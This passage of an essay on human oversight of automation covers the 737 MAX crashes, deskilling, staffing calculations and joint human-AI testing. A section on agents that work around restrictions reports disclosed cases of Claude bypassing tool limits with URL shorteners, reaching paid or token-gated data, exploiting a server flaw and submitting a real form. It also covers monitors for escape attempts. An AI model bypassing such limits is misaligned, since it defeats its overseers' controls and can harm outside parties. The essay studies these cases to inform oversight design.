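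Pilots could stop or reverse each stabilizer movement with switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, which moved the stabilizer again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. At one point, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, but they only partly countered the last few.

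The other override was a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor. On the plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. Their captain used the switches to turn the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

However, the cutout switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the stabilizer, which could cancel only one MCAS movement at a time but was the quickest way to rebalance the plane. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew apparently used the switches while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, and then had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew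 had turned the motor back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the nose dropped.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement, counter it at once and follow the procedure they had learned. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. But when Boeing tested them in a simulator, it reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently than Boeing had assumed.

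Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. Several have little to do with the design of MCAS. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the crew managed workload and communication poorly, as some of them had in training. The previous crew's log entry left out the continuous stick shaker and the procedure that had worked, so the next crew had to work out the problem without that information.

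Investigators still disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. Ethiopia's final report attributes the second crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB contested the report, saying in comments quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. The NTSB may be right, but designers also have to ask how often ordinary crews would recover with several alarms going off.

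The FAA (2020) settled the design question by requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Boeing made four main changes to the software:

- MCAS now compares both sensors, so one bad reading can't set it off.
- It acts once per event, and can act again only after the plane has returned to a low angle.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the column.
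- A separate monitor detects false stabilizer commands and shuts them down.

The first three also apply well to an agent that restarts overloaded servers. It should check a second reading before it acts and never restart so many servers at once that an engineer can't restore service. If the engineer cancels a restart, the cancellation should hold until she lifts it or the agent has new evidence to show her. An agent that tries again five minutes later because the same faulty gauge still reads high has the same flaw as MCAS.

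### Eighteen aviation cases

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) uses its title to describe automation that has a mistaken model of the world, has a great deal of authority and gives the people around it little information. Rayo and colleagues looked for such behavior in eighteen aviation cases they re-analyzed in 2025. In each case, they traced how the people, the machines and the actual situation became mismatched, and whether and how the mismatch was resolved.

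According to Woods, automated systems could hide each other's faults and could also constrain, counteract or overrule a crew trying to fix a worsening situation. When one system compensated for another, it could put the plane into an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Safeguards meant to contain a failure sometimes failed too, and hidden links between systems could make two backups behave like one.

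Authority was another source of trouble. The automation sometimes changed its own setup without making this clear, which added to crews' doubts about what controlled what. Control then reached the crew late and all at once, often with less time to diagnose the fault than they expected. Even so, Rayo and colleagues gave crews a central role in resolving these problems, which they did by reconfiguring the automation. (Eighteen incidents and accidents can show how control breaks down, but not how often it does.)

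Companies that run several agents can easily create this confusion again. Suppose the engineer at the cloud company pauses the repair agent because its restarts are making an outage worse. A scheduling agent detects that the overloaded machines aren't being restarted and gives the job to a spare copy of the repair agent. Both agents are working as designed, but the restarts continue against her order. She needs to be able to pause the restarts themselves, so that her order applies to every agent that could restart a machine.

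### Handing over in time

A handover is the transfer of control over a task between an agent and a person. Handovers to a person tend to come late because an agent usually keeps trying as long as it can still do something, so the person takes over after the easy options are gone.

A designer can work backward from the deadline. In the overnight copy, the agent will run out of workers at 2 a.m. Suppose the engineer needs 10 minutes to wake up and sign in, 15 to understand the problem and 35 to fix it. The agent has to call her by 1 a.m., when the copy is still running at full speed and nothing looks wrong. If it waits until 2 a.m., the copy will have been slowing down for an hour before she can fix it. These estimates should come from practice runs at night, because an engineer who is already at her desk will be much faster. (They also assume that she still has the skill to do the job, which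 is a separate problem.)

The call should tell her what will happen if nobody acts, and by when. She also needs to know what the agent has already tried, which steps are unfinished, and what it will keep doing while she works. In this case the agent can continue copying while she investigates, so she doesn't have to take on the whole job at once.

Mike Carriker, then a chief pilot at Boeing, described two ways to make such a transfer smoother, according to Rosenkrans. One was to let pilots switch between flight control modes in flight without feeling a bump. The other was to give pilots the same capability as the automatic system and encourage them to practice using it. An engineer who takes over from an agent often has fewer tools than the agent had. If the agent could add workers with one command but she has to edit a configuration file on each machine, she will fall behind even if she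 fully understands the problem.

The person and the agent also both have to know who is in control. Pilots make this clear by saying aloud who has the controls and having the other pilot repeat it. For software, a designer can give each task a lock that only one party can hold, and display the holder's name. When the person hands the task and its lock back, her changes may have made the agent's old plan wrong, so the agent should read the current state of the system and show her a revised plan before it starts.

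### Approving, limiting and interrupting

People mostly direct today's agents in four ways, which they can combine. The oldest is to approve each action before the agent takes it. In a discussion of unmanned vehicles, the National Academies describe this as management by consent, in which the system makes a decision and asks the operator to approve it. The table compares the four ways for an agent that takes 3,600 actions in a night, assuming one in a hundred is risky.

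| Way of directing | Demand on the engineer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 5 hours, at 5 seconds each | She stops reading |
| Approve risky actions | 18 minutes, at 30 seconds each | Something has to recognize the risk |
| Set standing policies | An hour or two beforehand | The agent may find a route they don't cover |
| Interrupt at will | None until she steps in | She has to notice in time |

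People seem to change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience with it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. But people who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have been more comfortable with it from the start.

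Approval can also turn into routine clicking. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of its permission prompts. That doesn't prove that they had stopped reading, since most of the requests may have been fine. If two requests in a hundred are harmful, a careful user who refuses both and five harmless ones approves 93 percent, as does a careless user who refuses seven at random. But the careless user has an 86 percent chance of approving both harmful requests.

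A company can test whether people read approval requests or just click through them by planting a few that they ought to refuse, with the harmful step disabled, and counting how many they approve. Response times also help, because nobody can read a 40-line command in one second. If people are just clicking, adding another prompt will probably make them read even less. It would be better to remove the prompts for actions that the engineer can easily undo and have the rest describe the consequence. An engineer is much less likely to approve "Delete 7.2 million records that have no other copy?" by accident than a prompt that gives only the name of a command.

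Asking only about risky actions depends on recognizing them, and an action can look routine until someone considers its consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Submitting a form is an ordinary step in a test on a practice site, but on a real site it can send false information to people who will act on it.

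### Agents that work around a restriction

The same disclosure shows how standing policies can fail. Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but they still matter for design because Claude bypassed barriers when it should have stopped or asked.

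A limit in one tool covers only the routes through that tool. If a company doesn't want an agent to reach a website, it should block the site on the network, so that shortened links to it are blocked too. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That is reasonable for tests, but impractical for an agent whose job requires the web.

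Software can also stop an agent automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, which is a hard stop on Jalaeian and colleagues' scale. Ending the task does little harm in a test, but a company using such a classifier on live work would need to plan for what an abruptly ended task leaves behind.

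Developers can also try to change what the model does when a rule blocks it. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published by THE Journal in September 2026. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The rule leaves an agent free to try any permitted route, although a critic could object that it makes the agent brittle, since a resilient team needs members who improvise. Failing can be useful if the agent reports which rule blocked it, because the engineer may know that the rule is out of date or know another way to get the data. If the agent quietly works around the rule, she won't find out that it was blocking the work or that it no longer stops the agent.

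When all of this fails, someone has to be able to stop the agent quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take three or four more actions in that time, and a job running a thousand such agents would take about 3,500. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to stop the job. If that takes ten minutes, cutting the 35 seconds to 5 would help very little. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo its actions or end programs it has already started.

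### When the machine should win

Giving people final control can cause accidents. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. With the protection working, the same pull on the stick would not have stalled the plane.

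Automation that blocks a dangerous command is easier to get right than automation that flies a plane out of trouble. Flight-envelope limits do the first by keeping a plane within the speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. Airbus normally makes these limits firm, while Boeing has tended to let pilots push past them with extra force. Rosenkrans reports that Terry Lutz, an Airbus test pilot, expected future planes from both companies to keep some basic protection even when parts of the hydraulic, electrical or flight control systems had failed. Lutz was much more doubtful about a "big red button" that would recover a plane automatically, because testing it in every unusual situation would be very difficult.

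MCAS was also supposed to keep the plane away from dangerous angles, so it is a warning against trusting a machine's protection too readily. A firm limit makes sense when the danger is well understood, the person has no time to reconsider, and independent readings confirm the danger. The limit should also leave the person enough control to reach their goal another way. The original MCAS did not meet the last two conditions, because it depended on one sensor and could take away control that the pilots needed.

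An engineer overseeing the overnight copy can face a similar limit. Suppose at 12:30 a.m. she misreads the progress bar and tries to delete the old database to free disk space. The system can check for itself that more than six million records exist only there. It should refuse, even though she is in charge, because the deletion would be permanent and waiting would do very little harm. She could still free space in other ways, and a second engineer could lift the block if it was mistaken.

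An order to stop the agent is different, and she should be able to give one at any time without a reason. The system can still control how the work stops. If she shuts everything down in the middle of a batch, the database should discard the unfinished part, so that no customer is left with half a record.

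## Keeping human capacity and skill in reserve

The plan for the overnight copy allowed the engineer 35 minutes to fix the slow workers once she was awake and understood the problem. She could probably have done that when the company bought the agent, because she was still tuning databases every week. If the agent has done all the tuning since then, she may need two hours, and the copy will run late even though the agent called her on time. It will also run late if she is still skilled but three other agents have called her first. The company needs to keep both her skill and some of her time in reserve, and it can lose either without noticing while the agents are doing well.

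### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits, is the classic account of how operators lose their skills. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, and they also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. So they do the rarest and hardest work without the routine work that used to prepare them for it.

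Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly in a few moves, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting and correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a beginner. He will also have trouble telling whether a swing in the output comes from a fault in the plant or from misjudging his last move. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

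Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An engineer woken by a phone call starts without one. Monitoring is a poor way to maintain that picture, because even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Asking them to write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

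Her final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) quotes the psychologist James Reason making the same point, and adds that the operators of such systems may never get past novice level. In a later review, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch considered the problems still unresolved.

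Bainbridge also raised the possibility that users may learn less from a screen that takes no effort to read, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means. The redesigned screen for the overnight copy would help the engineer catch tonight's fault, but she might learn less about databases from it than from the confusing old one. That isn't a good reason to keep the old screen, but it does mean she needs to practice somewhere else.

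### Capacity for maneuver

Woods calls the unused ability to respond "capacity for maneuver". A person, agent or team reaches saturation when current demands use it all. The risk of saturation depends on how much capacity is left relative to present and coming demands. An engineer with one free hour is at low risk on a quiet night but at high risk if a storm is heading for the data center. Woods (2018) also stresses that the ability to stretch has to exist before the system needs it.

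In Woods's theory, no unit can have enough capacity for every surprise, so units need help from their neighbors to survive. When one gets close to saturation, its neighbors can take over some of its work or lend it people. But neighbors can also make things worse. Woods cites a study of a hospital whose units protected themselves from saturation in ways that sometimes left other units less able to adapt. For example, if a full ward delays accepting patients, they stay in emergency department beds that the next patients arriving by ambulance may need.

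Woods wants engineers to treat the risk of saturation as something they can measure and control. In 2016 he, Amir Farjadian and Anuradha Annaswamy applied the idea to flight control, demonstrating what they called bumpless re-engagement, in which a pilot resumes control smoothly after something goes wrong. A longer paper in 2021 presented an architecture for people supervising automation. Flight control suits the idea because a plane's control surfaces have a limited range of movement, and software can measure how much of it is left. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 used up its range before the crew understood there was a problem. A system that tracked the remaining range could involve the crew before it ran out.

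It is harder to measure a person's remaining capacity, but a designer can make a rough estimate.

### A staffing calculation

Suppose one supervisor looks after ten agents. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An exception is a case that an agent can't settle and passes to her. Her load is the number of hours of work that reach her each hour:

*load* = *agents* × *exceptions per agent per hour* × *hours per exception*

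If each of her 10 agents raises 0.5 exceptions an hour and each exception takes her six minutes (0.1 hours), her load is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so she is busy half the time. A manager might conclude that she could handle 20 agents, which would bring her load to 1.

That would be a mistake even on an ordinary day, because exceptions arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and take widely varying times to handle, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 6 minutes at a load of 0.5 and 54 minutes at 0.9. At a load of 1, the queue has no stable length.

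Now suppose a disturbance triples the exceptions. She receives 15 an hour and can handle 10, so her load is 1.5 and five unhandled cases accumulate every hour. The company has several possible remedies:

| Remedy | During the disturbance | Cost on an ordinary day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run six agents instead of ten | 9 exceptions an hour, for a load of 0.9 | 40 percent less work done | A worse disturbance still saturates her |
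| Put a second person on call | A load of 0.75 each | On-call pay and training | The person may arrive late |
| Have agents pause until she answers | About six of the ten keep working, and the queue stops growing | Short delays after each exception | Some work can't wait |
| Triage | Urgent cases go first, but five an hour still accumulate | Very little | Sorting takes time, and an urgent case may look minor |

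Pausing works well because an agent waiting for an answer raises no new exceptions, so the flow of cases falls until she can keep up. It is a good default for a job like the overnight copy, provided nothing gets worse while the agent waits, but a bad one for repairing a live service, where a pause prolongs the outage.

For work that can't wait, the company needs the second person, and how soon the supervisor calls matters a great deal. If the second person becomes useful an hour after the disturbance starts, five cases will be waiting, which the two of them will clear in another hour. If the supervisor spends three hours hoping to catch up before she calls, 20 cases will be waiting when help arrives, and clearing them will take four hours. Similarly, by the time fire commanders are certain that they need more crews, it is too late to ask, so they try to keep some in reserve. A company could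 tell supervisors to call whenever the queue has grown for 20 minutes, even if they think they can manage.

Triage helps only if it is quick. If she spends a minute sorting each of the 15 cases, she has 45 minutes left and can handle seven or eight of them, which isn't enough if nine are urgent. If sorting takes 20 seconds per case, she has just enough time for all nine.

By the same calculation, a neighboring supervisor who also has ten agents and a normal load of 0.5 can lend just enough time to absorb the extra work, which leaves both supervisors fully loaded. If the same faulty update has hit both groups of agents, she has no time to lend.

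Skill affects the supervisor's load by changing how long each exception takes. If she is out of practice and needs 12 minutes instead of six, her load on an ordinary day is already 1, which leaves her no spare capacity when something goes wrong.

### Evidence that skill fades

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' performance without AI after they had become used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers had performed without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 percent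 of procedures. In the three months afterward, the rate in procedures they did without AI was 22.4 percent.

The drop is large, but the study was a simple before-and-after comparison. According to the review, the season, a change in the mix of patients or an existing trend could explain some of the drop.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

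| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but they didn't clearly learn from it. Their apparent gain at the end almost vanished once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in that group.

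The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31 percent after adjustment (plausible range 11 to 47 percent). In Norway, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 percent (range from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise). A loss of 11 to 24 percent would fit both, although the studies measured slightly different things. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

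Pedersen and colleagues also emphasize that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore wear off once people go back to working alone. That would help a hospital that gives up its AI, but it would be less help to an on-call engineer who uses an agent every day and then has to manage without it at 1 a.m., because her situation is more like that of the Polish doctors.

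Hand control is not always the better way to keep a person effective. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a simple system better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do. In another study, pilots reported that with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply when conditions outside the plane were abnormal but more deeply when the plane itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Requiring pilots to fly by hand whenever there is trouble could therefore use up the attention they need to diagnose it. It makes more sense for them to practice flying by hand when the workload is low.

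The colonoscopy findings apply only loosely to software. Endoscopists make the same kind of quick visual judgment many times a week, while an engineer may diagnose a serious database failure twice a year. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the rarer skill would fade faster, but neither colonoscopy study tested that. The way programmers spend their time has clearly changed. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Those hours give them plenty of practice at directing an agent, but how much they learn about the code probably depends on how closely they read it.

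### How much one engineer now supervises

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust in 11 days (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). The original had 535,496 lines of code. About 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. Willison (2026) found the new version in his copy of Claude Code that July.

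Sumner couldn't have read all the code. The final change added about a million lines, which would have taken him 1,400 hours at five seconds a line. Instead, two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong, and more than a million automated checks compared the new program's behavior with what Bun's users expected. Sumner monitored the output, and when he found a problem, he changed the process that had produced it.

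Sumner could supervise 64 agents alone without reaching saturation partly because one fix could solve a problem for all of them. Two minutes into the main run, the agents began interfering with one another by running commands that shelved or erased work in their shared files. Sumner had Claude add an instruction forbidding those commands, which solved the problem. In the staffing calculation, each exception takes a separate six minutes, but many exceptions with one cause may need only one fix. Sumner could also stop the agents and think whenever he wanted, because users still had the old version of Bun.

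Sumner also had a great deal of skill in reserve. He had written the first version of Bun himself in about a year, before language models could help. He had already moved part of it between languages by hand, and that experience convinced him to convert everything at once this time. Claude now does that kind of work, so a future supervisor will have to learn such lessons some other way.

The same shift is under way across Anthropic, which now owns Bun. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports figures from the company's October filing for its stock market listing. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly direct and review. The average engineer's daily volume of code was over 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer needed 20 minutes to read a day's code in 2024, she would now need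 more than 15 hours. Volume is only a rough guide to the work of supervising, though, and the filing doesn't define a contribution. Claude also leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

Anthropic doesn't expect that it can safely let Claude build new generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company will therefore need people who still understand the work, but they will have fewer chances to learn by doing it.

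### Practice, drills, rotation and protected time

The easiest remedy is to make the skill unnecessary. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, because then nobody has to stabilize the process in a hurry. If the overnight copy can stop safely and customers can stay on the old database for another day, the engineer can fix the workers in the morning at her own pace.

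Where people have to act, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. She didn't test this, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt it. The 19 endoscopists did 648 procedures without AI in the three months after it arrived, about two to three per person per week, and their detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, this much unassisted work didn't prevent it, although they might have done worse without it. An engineer who tunes databases by hand for two hours a week uses 5 percent of a 40-hour week. She should choose tasks she would have to do in an emergency and compare her diagnosis with the agent's afterward, because people learn little from practice without feedback.

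Drills are better suited to rare events. According to Bainbridge, a very basic simulator can teach people how a process behaves, and they need an expensive, realistic one only to learn fast, accurate reactions. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, but they can use faults that are new to trainees to give them practice in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge thought it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence.

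Some software companies practice handling failures on their live systems. The program Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random so that engineers get used to designing services that survive the loss. Woods describes companies that accept small failures even during important periods, then review them without blaming anyone. He says this builds general skills, such as recognizing an anomaly, coordinating across roles and deciding which functions to save first. His evidence comes from case studies, which show that the practice is workable but don't measure how much it improves recovery.

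A system can also come to depend on a drill. *The danger of hidden functional roles* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) explains that Chaos Monkey happens to restart servers before they have run long enough to develop certain faults. A company that turned it off for a few weeks as a precaution could encounter those faults for the first time. Bainbridge also warned against deliberately making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company that plants bad approval requests should therefore tell its engineers that it does so.

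Rotation means that engineers take turns looking after each other's systems. There is little direct evidence that it helps, but the staffing calculation shows why it might matter. A second person on call who has never worked with these agents might need 18 minutes per exception. She would handle about three an hour, and the backlog would keep growing. If a few days' work on the system each year cut that to 12 minutes, she would handle five an hour, just enough to stop the backlog from growing. But engineers who rotate often may not know any system really well, so two people per system is a reasonable compromise for a small company.

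All of this takes time, and spare time is easy to cut because a supervisor with a load of 0.5 looks half idle. If the company gives her ten more agents, it gains their output immediately but may not notice the harm for a year. It could protect her time by capping her ordinary load at, say, 0.6 and requiring a manager to approve anything higher in writing. She can use the quiet hours for practice as long as she can stop immediately when an exception arrives.

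A company with a limited budget should probably start with safe pausing, then run drills for the few jobs that can't pause. Regular manual practice is worth adding where speed depends on a physical or perceptual skill. (Whether keeping people ready is worth the total cost is a larger question.)

### Letting a skill go

Many skills disappear without harm. Few programmers could write the machine code that their programs turn into, and they manage perfectly well. A critic could likewise argue that an engineer who practices tuning databases is wasting time if the agent is better at it and always available. By this reasoning, the fall in the Polish endoscopists' unassisted detection rate wouldn't matter much either, as long as they always had AI and found more with it than they used to find alone.

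The critic is right about many skills, and a company that tries to preserve all of them will preserve none well. But "always available" is a hard condition to meet. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model Sumner had used for the port was later unavailable for a time because of US export controls. An agent can also be unavailable because its provider has an outage or because the failure it should be repairing has cut off its access.

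A company can decide which skills to maintain by asking what would happen if the agent disappeared in the middle of the job. If the work could wait, or another agent without the same weaknesses could take over, the skill can fade. Nobody at Bun needs to be able to convert half a million lines of code by hand, because the company could have waited a month for the model to come back. If the work can't wait, somebody has to be able to keep a basic service running, which usually takes much less skill than doing the agent's job. For the overnight copy, the engineer needs to know how to stop the workers, which database holds the correct records and how to keep customers connected to it, but she doesn't need to be able to write a faster copying program.

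People also use their skills to judge an agent's work, even when they never take over. A supervisor who can no longer tune a database may be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one that looks plausible. Occasional practice could be enough, since she might not need to tune quickly to judge proposals. Automated tests can also replace some of her judgment, as they did for Sumner, but somebody has to know what the tests should check.

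If Pedersen and colleagues are right that a loss of skill can be temporary, an expert who has stopped practicing may recover fairly quickly. But a new engineer who has always worked with agents would have to learn the skill from scratch, and the people who could teach her will eventually retire. A company that isn't sure whether it will need a skill again can let most of its experts stop practicing, as long as a few keep practicing and train someone new.

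## Testing the whole team under error and disruption

The company with the overnight copy now has a clearer screen for its engineer, several ways for her to step in, and a few colleagues who still practice tuning databases. It doesn't yet know whether all this works together. Even if the agent and the engineer can each diagnose most slowdowns correctly on their own, she may believe the agent on the one night it is wrong. In a 2021 briefing for test evaluators, IDA, a research institute that advises the US government on defense, said that measuring the person and the machine separately is not enough. It wanted objective, quantitative, mission-relevant measures of the team itself.

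Objective measures matter because people are poor judges of how much a machine has helped them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a 2025 METR study in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that is no reason to think people have become better at judging how much they help.

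A company can learn most of what it needs to know from two procedures. Joint activity testing measures how a machine's good, mediocre and bad advice changes people's judgment. In failure injection, testers break something while a team is working and time how long the team takes to recover.

### Joint activity testing, step by step

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University have been running joint activity tests since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe the aim as measuring how people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases, so that testers can anticipate cases they haven't tried. A company could use the method on an agent that diagnoses database faults:

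1. Run the agent on old incidents whose causes the company now knows.
2. Sort the incidents by how well the agent did. It may have found the cause, found the right part of the system but the wrong cause, or given a wrong answer that sounds plausible.
3. Choose equal numbers from each group, including some that people find easy and some that they find hard.
4. Have each engineer diagnose every incident once, half of them with the agent's answer and half without. Swap the halves for the other engineers, and don't tell anyone which answers are wrong.
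5. Score the diagnoses against the known causes, and report each group separately.

Suppose eight engineers work through twelve incidents, four from each group. That makes 96 diagnoses, 16 for each entry in the table. (The results are invented.)

| Agent's answer | Engineers correct without it | Engineers correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Partly right | 9 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
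| Wrong | 12 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All incidents | 31 of 48 | 30 of 48 |

When the agent is wrong, engineers get most incidents right alone, but fewer than a third when they can see its answer. The average in the bottom row hides this and suggests that the agent makes no difference. An average weighted for real use can hide it too. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, partly right 5 percent and wrong 5 percent, the same results give 63 percent correct without the agent and 89 percent with it, which looks like a strong reason to buy the agent.

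Eight engineers are also too few to detect small differences. With 16 diagnoses per entry, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 35 percentage points, and the true margin is wider because each entry covers only four incidents. Only the 44-point drop in the "wrong" row is big enough to take seriously. Most of the Ohio State group's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, so many of them must have had the same problem.

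Finding enough wrong answers gets harder as agents improve. If an agent is wrong on 2 percent of incidents, the company needs about 200 old incidents to find four wrong answers. A company with fewer incidents can give the agent an outdated log and let the agent make its own mistake. This is better than having a tester write a wrong answer, because engineers may spot an invented mistake more easily than a real one.

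Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page offering the method for license, describes plotting joint performance against difficulty. A steep drop is a sign of brittleness. The page also promises predictions beyond the tested conditions. That claim deserves some caution because nobody knows exactly where a system's limits are. A slope measured on twelve old incidents may be a useful warning about the next one, but it can't show what happens in a kind of failure that the company has never had.

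### The nurse experiment

The largest published test of this kind appeared in the journal npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. Morey, Rayo and Woods recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives the scale as 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. Depending on the condition, they also saw:

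- nothing from the AI;
- the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations by the AI that highlighted relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than they did without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These percentages compare how far the AI moved people's concern with how well the same people could tell emergencies from other cases unaided, so they aren't error rates and can exceed 100. Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for stable patients. The gap is 4 points, so a change of 100 percent is a shift of 4 points. The most misleading predictions would move concern by 3.8 to 4.8 points, so an emergency patient would drop from 7 to between 2.2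 and 3.2, close to the rating for stable patients. The best predictions would move concern by 2.1 to 2.7 points in the right direction.

The harm may look larger than the benefit partly because the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so their performance had more room to drop. The scale also stops at 10, which limits how much someone who already gives a 7 can improve. The harm is still real for a patient whose emergency a nurse rates as routine.

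An average would have hidden this difference. Suppose every prediction is either very good, with a 60 percent gain, or very misleading, with a 108 percent loss, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. The average effect is then positive whenever more than 64 percent of predictions are good. If 90 percent are good, the average is a 43 percent gain, and a hospital that saw only this figure would not know that one patient in ten was worse off with the AI.

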